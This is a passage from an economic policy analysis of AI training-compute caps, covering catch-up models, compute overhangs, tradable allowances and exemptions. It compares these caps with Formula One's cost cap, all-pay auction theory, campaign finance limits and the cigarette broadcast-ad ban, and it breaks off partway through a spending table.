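Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this kind of spread between two rival countries, and the same arithmetic can describe two labs. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

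(1/δ)·ln(1 + δ·G/a)

months. This takes longer than the follower's lag suggests, because there is less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Both numbers come from Lifland and colleagues' estimates of how far China trails the United States, so the model doesn't confirm them. Gan uses them to infer that learning from the leader supplies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress.

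A leader that reached a training cap would slow down but keep advancing, because it could still find better methods. If it advances at speed v and v is greater than a, the gap in Gan's model settles at (v − a)/δ. Gan estimates δ at about 10.6 percent a month. To use invented speeds, suppose the leader gains 4 points of ability a month before the cap and 1 point a month afterwards, while the follower's own research adds 0.5 points a month throughout. The gap would shrink from 33 points to about 5, and the follower's lag would fall from about eight months to about five, but the follower would never catch up.

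### A legal cap compared with a natural ceiling

Pilz and colleagues discuss a ceiling that arises without any law, when a model is already about as good at its task as anyone needs. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Cheaper training then does little for the leader, whose model has almost no room to improve, but it still helps everyone else.

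Small labs would catch up much faster at this kind of natural ceiling than under a legal cap. They would need to reach a fixed level of performance instead of a fixed number of operations, and better methods reduce the compute needed to reach it. The catch-up time becomes ln(R)/ln(h·m·b), where m is again the yearly gain from methods. With R = 100 and m = 2.8, a lab with a flat budget would need 3.4 years, compared with 13.7 under a legal cap. A lab with a doubling budget would need 2.2 years, compared with 4.5. Catching up takes longer under a legal cap because the leader uses each new method to improve its model with the same compute while the small lab saves up for a full-sized run.

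Other natural ceilings would help the smaller lab less. If chips or money ran short while more compute was still useful, the leader would probably keep its larger share, so the ratio between the two labs' compute would stay the same. Shared progress in methods would still bring their exam scores together, but the gap in task length could keep growing.

A legal cap would act more like the first kind of natural ceiling if lawmakers lowered it as methods improved, as Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would allow. If they lowered it by a factor of 2.8 each year, the best permitted model would stay about equally capable. The lab with R = 100 and a flat budget would then reach the cap in the same 3.4 years.

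### Caps that rise or come to an end

A small lab would take longer to reach a rising cap than a fixed one. If the limit grows by a factor of c each year, the catch-up time is ln(R)/ln(h·b/c). The online proposal for a limit that rises 58 percent a year gives c = 1.58. Under that limit, a small lab with a flat budget would never catch up, because the cap would rise faster than hardware got cheaper. With R = 100, a lab whose budget doubled every year would need about eight years instead of four and a half.

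The leader would still advance more slowly than without a cap. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the length of task a model can complete grows in proportion to compute when both are measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, growth of 58 percent a year is about 30 percent of the historical pace. If the same relationship holds for training compute, task length, which used to double every seven months, would take almost two years to double.

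If the government lifts a cap altogether, the gap could reopen within months. While a training cap lasted, a large lab could keep adding chips, even if it couldn't use them all in a single run. AI policy researchers call this an overhang, meaning that the lab could quickly build much more capable models once the cap ended. Suppose two labs both train at 10^25 FLOP with the same methods, and one has meanwhile built a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second. When the cap ends, that lab could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Its loss would fall from 0.14 above the floor to 0.07, while its rival's would stay at 0.14.

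After a cap ends, a lab might jump straight to where it would have been without the cap, or it might resume its old pace from where it left off. The result would probably fall between the two, because labs learn to manage very large training runs partly by doing slightly smaller ones.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out one case in between. In this model a lab stops its research for a while, but its compute keeps growing fast enough to double its research capacity every year. If the lab pauses for d years at the start, a milestone that it would have reached after t years arrives after T years, where

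2^T = 2^t + 2^d − 1

For a one-year pause and a milestone due after a year and a half, T is about 1.94 years. The milestone is five months late, so the lab has made up seven of the twelve months. A training cap is milder than a complete pause, but in both cases a lab recovers faster if it has been adding compute in the meantime, which large labs can best afford to do.

A temporary cap therefore brings a small lab level only if it lasts longer than the lab's catch-up time. If the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill lasted two years, the lab with R = 100 and a doubling budget would be less than halfway through the four and a half years it needs to catch up.

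An overhang can also favor the followers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause progress in AI software around 2030 but keep building data centers. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute. If the deal collapsed then, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors would run about 25 times faster than without the deal, but many more companies and countries would have enough compute to take part. The plan also makes all AI research public, and China's compute rises from a tenth of the American total to more than half by 2040. The followers would keep those gains if the deal ended.

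*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a similar risk for the leaders, in which a badly run pause uses up their lead and leaves the world with more compute for a faster race later. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than no slowdown.

Forethought leans towards restricting new chips and data centers first, while letting software advance slowly. A hardware cap would have a similar effect on the overhang, since a large lab couldn't stockpile chips to use when the restriction ended. The drawback, according to Forethought, is that software advances are more likely to leak to secret projects. Such leaks could make it easier for law-abiding small labs to catch up.

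A government could also raise a training cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once. A small lab that had reached the cap could then keep up as long as the amount of compute it could buy grew at least as fast as the cap. If the lab's budget doubled and hardware improved 1.4-fold each year, it could keep up with a cap that rose by up to 2.8-fold a year. If the cap rose at the historical rate of four- to fivefold a year, the lab would start to fall behind again.

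## Which advantages large labs keep under a cap

A small lab that reaches a training cap can train a model with as much compute as the leader can. But it may still have worse methods and data, fewer good researchers, too few chips to serve many customers, and hardly any customers. A training cap doesn't change most of these differences, and several of them matter more once labs can't compete on the size of their training runs.

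### Methods, data and staff

Private methods would probably decide which lab had the best model at the cap, given the differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. A cap on the final training run wouldn't restrict the research behind those methods. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimate that such research and other preparation account for as much as 90 percent of a model's full cost, which matches Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI. Appenzeller and Perault write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

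Methods do spread between labs. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and described its method. Ideas also spread from small labs to large ones. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) complain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that when academics or small companies publish something new, the leading companies adopt it at a larger scale. A training cap would weaken that advantage, because the leader could no longer use the idea in a larger training run than its inventor could.

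A cap also limits how much text a lab can train on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 10^25 FLOP can train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. With the quantity fixed, labs would compete on the quality of their text, and users are a good source of information about where a model goes wrong. Bornstein and Bedi cite a figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day for OpenAI and assume about 750 tokens for a prompt and its answer. At that rate, OpenAI's systems handle 17 trillion tokens in about nine days. The model itself writes much of this text, and privacy rules prevent the use of some of it. But the text also contains corrections and follow-up questions, which a lab without users can't easily buy and which would be more valuable under a cap.

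A training cap would have a mixed effect on large labs' advantage in hiring. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in private industry in 2023, which Bornstein and Bedi attribute to high pay and access to compute. Under a cap, a small lab could offer researchers the chance to work on a training run as large as any other lab's. The leading lab could still offer more chips for experiments, and it could use the money it saved on training to raise salaries.

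### Customers, the chips to serve them, and older models

Running a popular model takes much more compute than training one under a low cap. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical answer from a model with 500 billion parameters takes 8×10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, OpenAI would use 10^25 FLOP every five days. If inference used chips as efficiently as training, that compute would cost about $1.8 billion a year, compared with $25 million for one training run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A small lab can start with less capacity and rent more chips as it gains customers.

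The leader can also use spare capacity to get better answers from the same model. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of ten. If a test can recognize a correct program, twenty independent attempts raise the chance of success to 88 percent. A training cap increases this advantage by freeing chips for inference, while a hardware cap reduces it because every extra attempt takes chips from research or other customers.

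A cap doesn't directly affect distribution (the ways a company reaches customers, such as a popular app or a sales force), but it could make distribution decisive. If all the available models are about equally good, customers have little reason to leave a product they already use. A newcomer's best chance against a rival with more customers is a clearly better model, and a cap would make it harder to build one.

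Models trained before the cap could give their owners the biggest advantage, if the law lets them stay in service. The Sanders and Casar bill might not allow that, because it would ban even possessing systems with "precursor" traits. Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP leaves existing models alone. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a new model at the cap would match one trained with GPT-5's estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP after about 22 months. Matching a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would take four and a half years. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the largest runs were approaching that level.

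Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 in under six months, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may have helped. Under a cap, a lab that already owned a model above the limit could keep it private and use it only to train its own new models. Rivals could not legally train a teacher model of the same size.

### Who gets the chips

A training cap frees the chips that labs would have used for larger runs. If the labs rented them out or bought fewer new ones, chips would become cheaper for everyone else. The saving might be small, though. Suppose runs above the cap take up 10 percent of the industry's chips, and a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by about 1 percent. Releasing all those chips would then lower the price by about 10 percent. By the catch-up formula, a small lab with a flat budget would reach the cap four months sooner, and one with a doubling budget about five weeks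 sooner. If the leading labs kept the chips for experiments and inference, the price might not fall at all.

The effect of a hardware cap depends on whether every organization gets the same limit. If the leader has 100,000 chips, a small lab has 1,000, and the law freezes both at their current size, the leader keeps a hundredfold advantage however much money the small lab raises. A ban on new data centers, like the one Sanders proposed in March 2026, would have a similar effect. The small lab could still rent capacity, but labs would bid for a fixed supply, and the owners could charge more or refuse to rent to rivals.

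A uniform maximum of 50,000 chips would instead reduce the leader's advantage. The leader would have to sell or switch off half of its chips, which would probably lower their price, and the small lab could eventually grow to the same size. Hardware caps therefore favor companies that already hold chips only when the limit is based on present holdings or stops new supply.

### Tradable allowances

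Bornstein and Bedi propose a system of tradable allowances for the power that companies use for inference. They exclude training because they fear capping it would damage research. Each year a regulator would give every company above a certain size some free allowances, such as ten of one megawatt each. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for using more power than their allowances covered. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies would earn money by selling allowances to large, inefficient ones.

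To work out how much compute companies would use, they assume that each company chooses the number of operations x that maximizes

u = −x^(−k) − a·x

The first term represents the model's error, which falls as x rises, and k determines how fast. The second term is the cost of the operations, at a for each one. Theorem 1 gives the best choice without allowances:

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose the company has allowances for F operations and can trade them at a price of b per operation. By Theorem 2, the best choice becomes

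x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The company sells F − x* allowances, or buys them if that number is negative. Each operation now costs b more, because the company must either buy an allowance for it or forgo selling one. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, compute use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

The number of free allowances a company gets, F, moves money between companies but doesn't change how much compute each one uses, x*. In this example, a company with allowances for 10 units sells 2.9, a company with allowances for 5 buys 2.1, and both use 7.1. A company is better off if its free allowances cover at least 83 percent of its former use, while a newcomer with none has to buy all 7.1. The theorems don't show that the system would help small companies compete, because the model doesn't include customers or rivals and takes the price b as given.

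Whether small companies gain therefore depends on how the regulator hands out the allowances. Under "grandfathering", it bases them on past use:

A = γ·H

Here A is the number of allowances, H is the company's past power use, and γ is a fraction below one. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking:

A = O·B·C

O is the company's output, B is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per unit of output, and C is an adjustment. For example, the regulator could lower C to penalize a company for monopolistic behavior.

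The table compares the rules using two invented companies. A large lab produces 100 units every year and needs one megawatt per unit. A newcomer needs 0.6 megawatts per unit, and its output rose from zero two years ago to 4 units last year and 10 this year. Both γ and B are 0.9, and C is 1.

| Basis for allowances | Large lab (needs 100) | Newcomer (needs 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's power use | Gets 90, buys 10 | Gets 2.2, buys 3.8 |
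| Benchmark and this year's output | Gets 90, buys 10 | Gets 9, sells 3 |
| Benchmark and average output over the past two years | Gets 90, buys 10 | Gets 1.8, buys 4.2 |

Grandfathering allocates allowances by past use, so it favors incumbents over newcomers, who have little past use to count. Benchmarking rewards efficient newcomers, but only if the regulator counts current output. The European Union's carbon market, which Bornstein and Bedi mention as an example, uses a two-year rolling average of output. Under that method, a fast-growing company could be short of allowances even if it were very efficient.

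The proposal also measures output in operations and efficiency in watts per operation. That rewards companies with the newest chips, and rich labs can most easily afford those chips. A lab that learned to answer questions with half the operations would have allowances to spare at first, but its measured output would halve, and so would its later allocations. DeepSeek, the main example of efficiency in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, saved compute this way, by using only part of its model for each token.

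Benchmarking also undermines the theorem about compute use, which depends on a company's free allowances (F) being fixed. If a company gets more free allowances later by using more compute this year, it has less reason to cut back.

### Exemptions for small companies

Lawmakers can also protect small companies by exempting them from a rule, but they must then define "small". Appenzeller and Perault argue for a limit based on revenue instead of training compute or cost. A fixed compute limit covers more startups as chips get cheaper. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $25 million today will cost about $9 million in three years. Appenzeller and Perault cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters. Two years later, that rule would have covered almost any developer with a competitive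 model.

Several companies may contribute to one model. DeepSeek made one of its small models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples from its own R1. By one estimate, the final step probably cost less than $1,000, but all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Revenue is easier to measure than the full cost of developing a model, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

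Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this argument because it invests in startups that such rules would spare. A startup can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it sells anything, so a revenue threshold would exempt some companies that are small only in revenue. Who is exempt also depends on where the threshold is set. The proposals that Appenzeller and Perault discuss range from $5 million in Colorado to $100 billion in Texas. OpenAI expected revenue of a little over $13 billion in 2025, so the Texas threshold would have exempted it.

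Their argument is about compliance costs. An exemption from a training cap would be much more valuable, because it would let a small lab build models that the leaders couldn't. That would help it compete more than anything else in this section. But the exemption would also defeat the purpose of a cap meant to delay dangerous systems, and it would give investors a strong reason to move their money to exempt labs. Large labs might also hand their work to exempt companies, as Lifland and colleagues fear they would under SB 27.

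### Open projects

Open projects could gain more from a fixed cap than other small developers would. Once any company publishes the weights of a model trained at the cap, every project can build on it without paying for a training run. The model would become outdated only as methods and data improved, whereas without a cap it soon falls behind as the leaders train on a larger scale.

But many open projects depend on well-funded companies to train the original model. Appenzeller and Perault mention Nous Research, which fine-tunes Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek, which built its small models on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Last winter's Chinese open-weight models exceed the draft treaty's limit, so under that limit open projects would have had to keep using older models or pay to train their own. Even under a higher cap, companies might stop publishing their weights. A company may publish them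 to attract users while it trails the leaders, then prefer to charge for its model once it has caught up.

The effect of a cap also depends on how the law counts fine-tuning. If the law adds fine-tuning compute to the compute used to train the original model, nobody can legally fine-tune a model already at the cap. If it counts the two separately, several developers can take turns training the same model and together exceed the cap.

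Some proposals would make publication harder. The draft treaty's information-security rules might prohibit publishing the weights of the larger models it allows. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, regulators might hesitate to approve a release that the developer can't take back. Limits on publishing methods would hurt open projects more than large labs, which can rely on their private research.

### Formula One's spending cap

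Formula One, a motor-racing championship in which each team designs its own car, has capped team spending since 2021. In 2019, Mercedes spent about $484 million and won the championship, while Williams spent $141 million and came last (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2023). The cap began at $145 million and fell to $135 million by 2023, close to what the poorest team had been spending. It excludes drivers' salaries, the pay of the three highest-paid staff, and marketing (Barretto, 2026: *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*). Engines have had their own cap since 2023.

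A second rule limits wind-tunnel tests and airflow simulations, and allows weaker teams more of both. The top team gets 224 wind-tunnel runs in each of the year's six testing periods, and the bottom team gets 368 (Straw, 2026, *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots*). A similar rule for AI would allow the weakest labs to use the most compute.

The teams did get closer for a while. Motorsport Week's *FIA outline pros and cons to F1 cost cap* (2023) reported that most had converged, apart from the dominant Red Bull. In qualifying, the timed laps that set the starting order, the slowest team trailed the fastest by an average of 3.64 seconds in 2017 and 1.14 seconds in 2025. *F1’s 2026 reset spreads field out to its widest since 2017* (2026) reported that the gap widened again to 3.63 seconds in the first three races of 2026, after new technical rules took effect and a new team, Cadillac,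 joined.

Researchers have found little evidence that the cost cap made Formula 1 more competitive. *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance* (Foghsgaard and Nymand, 2024), a master's thesis on the races from 1998 to 2023, found no improvement within races, within seasons or between seasons. New rules on car design took effect in 2022, only a year after the cap, so their effects are hard to separate. *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance* (Prince) found that the spread of lap times fell 8.8 percent between 2021 and 2022 and attributed this to the design rules. The cap was in force in both seasons, so it can't easily explain the drop.

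Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, measured how much the order of drivers changed between the start and finish of each race from 1950 to 2024, then looked for years in which the trend shifted. They found no shift when the cap began in 2021, but their main test couldn't have detected one then because it requires at least 15 percent of the seasons, or about eleven, on each side of a shift. A version that required only 5 percent could have detected one, and it found no shift after the early 1990s. This is still weak evidence because it rests on four seasons under the cap. The measure also counts places that drivers gain when other cars break down, and breakdowns are now less common.

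Mercedes won the 2026 Formula 1 constructors' championship, with Ferrari, McLaren and Red Bull in the next three places, according to El Destape's *Así quedó la Copa de Constructores de la Fórmula 1* (2026). Straw had predicted in April that these four teams would dominate because they had built better facilities and learned more during the years of unlimited spending. From 2021 to 2024, the rules let the poorest teams spend up to $20 million extra on facilities, compared with $6 million for the three richest, but this didn't eliminate the richer teams' head start. Straw expects the cap to take more than a decade to have its full effect.

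McLaren shows that a Formula 1 team can move up under a cap. It was in the middle group for facility spending and buys its engines from another manufacturer, yet it won three of the four drivers' and teams' titles in 2024 and 2025. But a cap can also hold a weaker team back. An official of the FIA, the sport's governing body, told Motorsport Week that teams now struggle to fix a bad car by spending more on it.

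### Where the racing money went

Some of the money that teams could no longer spend became profit. In the first year of the cap, Mercedes cut its spending by £27.4 million and its profit rose from £13 million to £68.8 million, partly because revenue also grew, according to Autosport. Its administrative staff, who don't count toward the cap, grew from 157 to 173, according to Front Office Sports' *With expenses restricted Mercedes F1 profits rise*.

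Teams also found ways around the cap. It counted only part of the pay of employees who split their time with other projects, so the top teams grew to as many as 1,500 staff each, according to *F1 moves to close budget cap loopholes* (2024). Several teams had engineering divisions that designed bicycles, yachts and road cars. The FIA suspected that some were using this work to gain knowledge for their racing cars, and in 2023 it banned such transfers unless the work counted towards the cap, Autosport reported. Since 2026, the cap has covered the full cost of anyone who spends any time on Formula One. A lab under a training cap could similarly use many small experiments or a partner company to learn what it would have learned from a large run.

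The cap seems to have narrowed the financial gap between teams more than the gap on the track. Coch, in *F1 team valuations surge as Ferrari tops billion-dollar boom*, gives these estimates of what the teams are worth, in billions of dollars:

| Team | 2020 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari | 2.0 | 7.1 | 3.6-fold |
| Mercedes | 1.8 | 6.4 | 3.6-fold |
| McLaren | 0.74 | 5.2 | 7-fold |
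| Haas | 0.28 | 1.9 | 7-fold |
| Williams | 0.18 | 2.7 | 15-fold |

Ferrari was worth eleven times as much as Williams in 2020 and less than three times as much in 2026. The cap isn't the only reason the gap narrowed. Formula One began dividing prize money more equally in 2021, the sport became more popular, and the 2020 figure for Williams is its sale price when it was close to bankruptcy. Autosport's *How F1 became a multi-billion dollar industry* says that the intended levelling "hasn't entirely happened", but that capped costs and rising revenue left teams with money at the end of the year for the first time.

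### How far the comparison with AI holds

Formula One's cap covers nearly everything that makes a car faster, and other rules also help the weaker teams. A training cap would restrict only one kind of spending, so it should do less to level the competition. Formula One also limits the number of teams, which raises the value of the existing ones. Cadillac paid about $500 million to join. Anyone can start an AI lab, though a licensing system like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill could make permission to compete similarly scarce.

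In other ways, AI labs could catch up faster than racing teams. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so an early lead in hardware fades sooner than the advantage from a wind tunnel, which can stay useful for decades. Labs can also build on published weights or distill a model they can access, while racing teams have no equally direct way to copy a rival's car. And a lab with a slightly worse model can still sell it cheaply to customers who don't need the best, whereas a racing team that is 1 percent slower may never win, because racing rewards only rank.

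A cap on AI would be harder to enforce than Formula 1's cost cap. The FIA audits only eleven teams, all of which need its permission to race, yet it didn't announce until October 2022 that Red Bull had overspent in 2021. Red Bull's penalty included a fine, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm all 10 F1 teams operated below Cost Cap in 2022*. A lab that exceeded a training cap could sell its model for a year before regulators found out, and the profits might far exceed any fine.

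## How a spending cap changes what rivals spend in a race

Formula One's budget cap turned some of the teams' spending into profit. A limit on AI labs could do the same if each lab spent less. But economists who study contests have shown that capping every rival's spending can raise their total spending. When one side is clearly ahead, the other has little reason to spend much. A cap that makes the race closer can lead the weaker side to increase its spending by more than the stronger side cuts its own.

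### A race in which everyone pays

The simplest model of such a race is the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, used it to study limits on lobbying spending, because lobbyists who fail don't get their money back. They say the results may extend to research and development, where limiting each firm's spending could raise total spending and bring the innovation sooner. That would be a bad outcome for people who want a cap to slow AI.

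Suppose the prize is worth v1 to the stronger side and a smaller amount, v2, to the weaker side. For example, a lab with more customers would earn more from the same model. Neither side can settle on a predictable bid, because the other would then bid slightly more or drop out, so both vary their bids at random. Without a cap, the stronger side wins with probability

1 − v2/(2·v1)

and the two sides together spend, on average,

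v2·(v1 + v2)/(2·v1)

If the prize is worth 10 to one side and 6 to the other, the stronger side wins 70 percent of the time and the two sides together spend 4.8 on average. The weaker side never bids more than 6, so the stronger side doesn't need to either. The stronger side picks a bid between 0 and 6 at random and spends 3 on average. The weaker side bids nothing 40 percent of the time and spends 1.8 on average.

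Under a cap below 3, the stronger side can no longer outbid a rival that spends the full amount allowed, so the weaker side can always get an even chance by bidding the cap. The prize is worth 6 to the weaker side, so an even chance is worth 3, which is more than the bid costs. Both sides therefore bid exactly the cap. In the table, each side's payoff is its average winnings minus its spending.

| Cap on each side | Total spending | Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff |
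|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 70% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 5.8 | 50% | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A cap of 2.9 cuts the stronger side's average spending by only 0.1 and raises the weaker side's by 1.1. Total spending rises under any cap between 2.4 and 3 and falls under a cap below 2.4. A cap between 3 and 6 doesn't change either side's average. With a cap of 5, for instance, the stronger side bids 5 a third of the time and between 0 and 4 the rest of the time, which still averages 3.

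The stronger side loses from a loose cap because it gives up its advantage and saves almost nothing. Under a cap below 1, its savings outweigh the lost advantage, and both sides do better than without a cap. A leading lab that cared only about profit might therefore oppose a loose cap and support a tight one.

A cap can increase total spending only if the rivals are unequal. If both sides valued the prize at 6, they would spend 6 in total without a cap, and no cap could raise that. If the stronger side valued it at 60 and the weaker side still at 6, the weaker side would nearly always give up, and total spending would average only 3.3. A cap of 2.9 would then raise the total to 5.8.

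### A third rival

Che and Gale also consider races with more than two potential bidders. Without a cap, only the two that value the prize most spend anything. A low enough cap brings in others, because they can get an equal chance of winning for an amount they can justify spending.

Suppose a third rival values the prize at 5.4. It would stay out of the uncapped race. It would also stay out if the cap were 2, because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth only 1.8 to it. At a cap of 1.75, it joins, and all three rivals spend the maximum. Lowering the cap from 2 to 1.75 therefore raises total spending from 4 to 5.25, which is more than the 4.8 they would spend without any cap.

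This helps the third rival but hurts the leader, whose payoff falls from 4 without a cap to about 1.6. Even a cap close to zero would leave the leader with at most 3.3, a third of the prize. The leader therefore gains from a tight cap only if the race stays two-sided. A licensing system that limited the number of AI developers could keep newcomers out, so a leading lab might prefer a cap with licenses to a cap alone.

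New entrants can raise total spending only so far. If k rivals take part, each pays the cap for a one-in-k chance of winning, so together they can't spend more than the prize is worth to the rival who values it least. In this model, a cap can therefore never quite double total spending.

### Caps that rivals can exceed at a cost

Many real caps are less rigid than the one in the model. American baseball and basketball teams that exceed the salary cap pay a "luxury tax" on the excess. Other competitors spend in ways the rules don't cover. The University of Oregon, bound by strict rules on recruiting athletes, spent $3 million on its football locker room. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, use these examples to argue that a cap often just makes bidding more expensive above a certain point. They show that when both sides face the same costs, such a cap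 doesn't change total spending or either side's chance of winning.

Each side can be treated as choosing how much to pay instead of how much to bid. Whoever pays more still makes the higher bid, so the race is the same as before. In the example, average spending is still 3 for the stronger side and 1.8 for the weaker side, and the odds remain 70 to 30.

The cap reduces how much the rivals' money buys. If the cap is 2 and the fine equals the excess, a bid of 4 costs 6, including a fine of 2. The highest bid the weaker side can justify falls from 6 to 4, and average total bids fall from 4.8 to about 3.7. The remaining 1.1 goes to whoever collects the fines.

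A rival can also stay within the cap and spend the remaining money on a less effective substitute. For example, an AI lab that has reached a cap on training could hire more researchers or buy better data. If these improved its model less per dollar than a larger training run would have, progress would slow while total spending stayed the same.

Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, accept this result but point out that rivals often face different costs. One lobbyist may be much better at raising money than another, and a cap on money would then hurt the better fundraiser more. Any change that brings the stronger side's costs closer to the weaker side's makes the race closer and raises total spending.

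If the prizes stay at 10 and 6 and each bid costs the stronger side half what it costs the weaker side, their formula gives average total spending of 2.4 without a cap, and the weaker side wins 15 percent of the time. If a cap forces the stronger side to use less effective substitutes, so that its bids cost three quarters of what the same bids would cost its rival, average total spending rises to 3.6 and the weaker side wins 22.5 percent of the time. The stronger side's payoff falls from 7 to 5.5.

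The kind of penalty also matters. Che and Gale find that a fine has no effect on total costs even when one side raises money more easily, because that side can also pay the fine more easily. A punishment such as prison adds the same burden to both sides' costs, which narrows the stronger side's relative advantage and raises total costs. The prison sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill could have this effect, but part of the higher total would be the risk of punishment rather than investment.

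### Many rivals and many prizes

The theoretical result is different when a race has many participants and many prizes, like competition for research grants or college places. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) proves that a rigid cap always lowers total costs in a large enough contest.

In one of their examples, with the numbers scaled up, 300 firms compete for 150 identical prizes. The firms value a prize at amounts spread evenly from zero to $100 million. Without a cap, the 150 firms with the highest values spend $50 million each and win, and the others spend nothing, for a total of $7.5 billion. With a cap of $25 million per firm, another 50 firms enter. All 200 firms then spend $25 million each for a three-in-four chance of a prize, but total spending falls to $5 billion.

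The cap brings in new competitors here too, but their spending doesn't make up for what the original competitors cut. In a two-sided race, a small change in the cap can lead a rival that often gave up to spend the maximum, which is a large part of the total. The same change in a race with hundreds of firms affects only the few that were undecided about entering.

Olszewski and Siegel find one exception, in which a cap raises total effort, though not total spending. If each unit of effort beyond the first 25 costs four times as much as the earlier ones, each winner in the uncapped race stops at about 31 units and spends $50 million. A cap of 25 units then raises total effort from about 4,700 to 5,000 units, because the 50 new firms add more than the original 150 cut. Total spending still falls from $7.5 billion to $5 billion. If the effort were AI research, a cap could in principle produce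 more research with less money.

### Which version fits AI

AI has few labs at the frontier, which makes it more like Che and Gale's race than a contest with hundreds of firms. But coming second in AI can still be very profitable. Suppose the loser in the first example receives 40 percent of the prize's value to it. The two sides then compete only for the remaining 60 percent, so total spending without a cap falls from 4.8 to about 2.9. A cap between 1.44 and 1.8 would still raise total spending. If many labs could earn good profits behind the leader, the result would probably be closer to Olszewski and Siegel's.

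The other important difference is that labs compete with several inputs, and a training cap limits only one. If we count only large training runs, a low cap would almost certainly reduce total spending. If five leading labs each spent $500 million a year on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, they would spend $2.5 billion in total. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, they would need a hundred runs at $25 million each to spend that much. Such a cap is far below the narrow range in which a cap raises spending in the two-sided example.

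A compute cap might not reduce total spending on the race, because labs can put the money into other inputs. Kaplan and Wettstein's model suggests that total spending would stay about the same. Che and Gale's reply suggests that it could rise if the cap forces the leaders, but not the followers, to switch to less effective uses of money. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would do this, since it would restrict the leaders but not developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 took less compute than that.

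All these models keep the value of the prize fixed, which is a doubtful assumption for AI. A cap might make the best permitted AI model less useful, and customers would then pay less for it. If the prize in the first example lost half its value to both sides, they would spend 2.4 instead of 4.8 even without a binding limit on their bids. The models also assume that each side can raise as much money as the prize justifies. A small lab that can't raise $25 million gains nothing from a cap at that level.

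### Limits on political contributions

Che and Gale developed their theory to explain lobbying, and American campaign finance offers a rough test of it. In the 1970s, Congress capped donations to candidates for federal office at $1,000 per election from an individual and $5,000 from a political action committee (PAC). A PAC collects money from a group, such as a company's employees, and passes it on to candidates.

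Both the number of givers and total spending rose afterwards. The Federal Election Commission counted 608 PACs at the end of 1974 and 4,009 ten years later. Che and Gale report that congressional campaign spending doubled between 1976 and 1992, after adjusting for inflation. In *Political contribution caps and lobby formation*, Drazen, Limão and Stratmann (2007) find more generally that interest groups become more involved in campaign finance after caps come into force.

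The example with a third rival predicts this. A small interest group that can't match a $100,000 donation can match one of $5,000. If each PAC had given one candidate the maximum for one election, their donations would have totaled $3 million in 1974 and $20 million in 1984.

The evidence for a causal link is weak, however. The legal changes that introduced the limits also made it easier to form PACs, and a 1975 ruling confirmed that companies could set them up for their employees, so the number of PACs might have grown almost as fast without any limit on contributions. Che and Gale themselves say that the rise in campaign spending doesn't settle the question, because other things changed and donors could avoid the limits by giving "soft money" to parties. They find some indirect support in research showing that close elections attract more contributions, since limits might make elections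 closer.

The comparison with AI is also loose. A group can start a PAC with little more than paperwork and a bank account, whereas a new AI lab needs researchers and chips before it can benefit from a cap. The number of labs should therefore grow much less than the number of PACs did.

### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio but didn't limit tobacco companies' total spending. A training cap is more like this ban than like limits on political contributions, because the ban took away the most important of several ways to compete.

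The table shows the companies' spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. It is based on figures the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected and published in its *Cigarette Report for 2014* (2016). The "other" category included television and radio in 1970.

| Type of spending | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 104 | 304 |
| Magazines | 50 | 131 | 266 |
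| Outdoor advertising | 7 | 84 | 193 |
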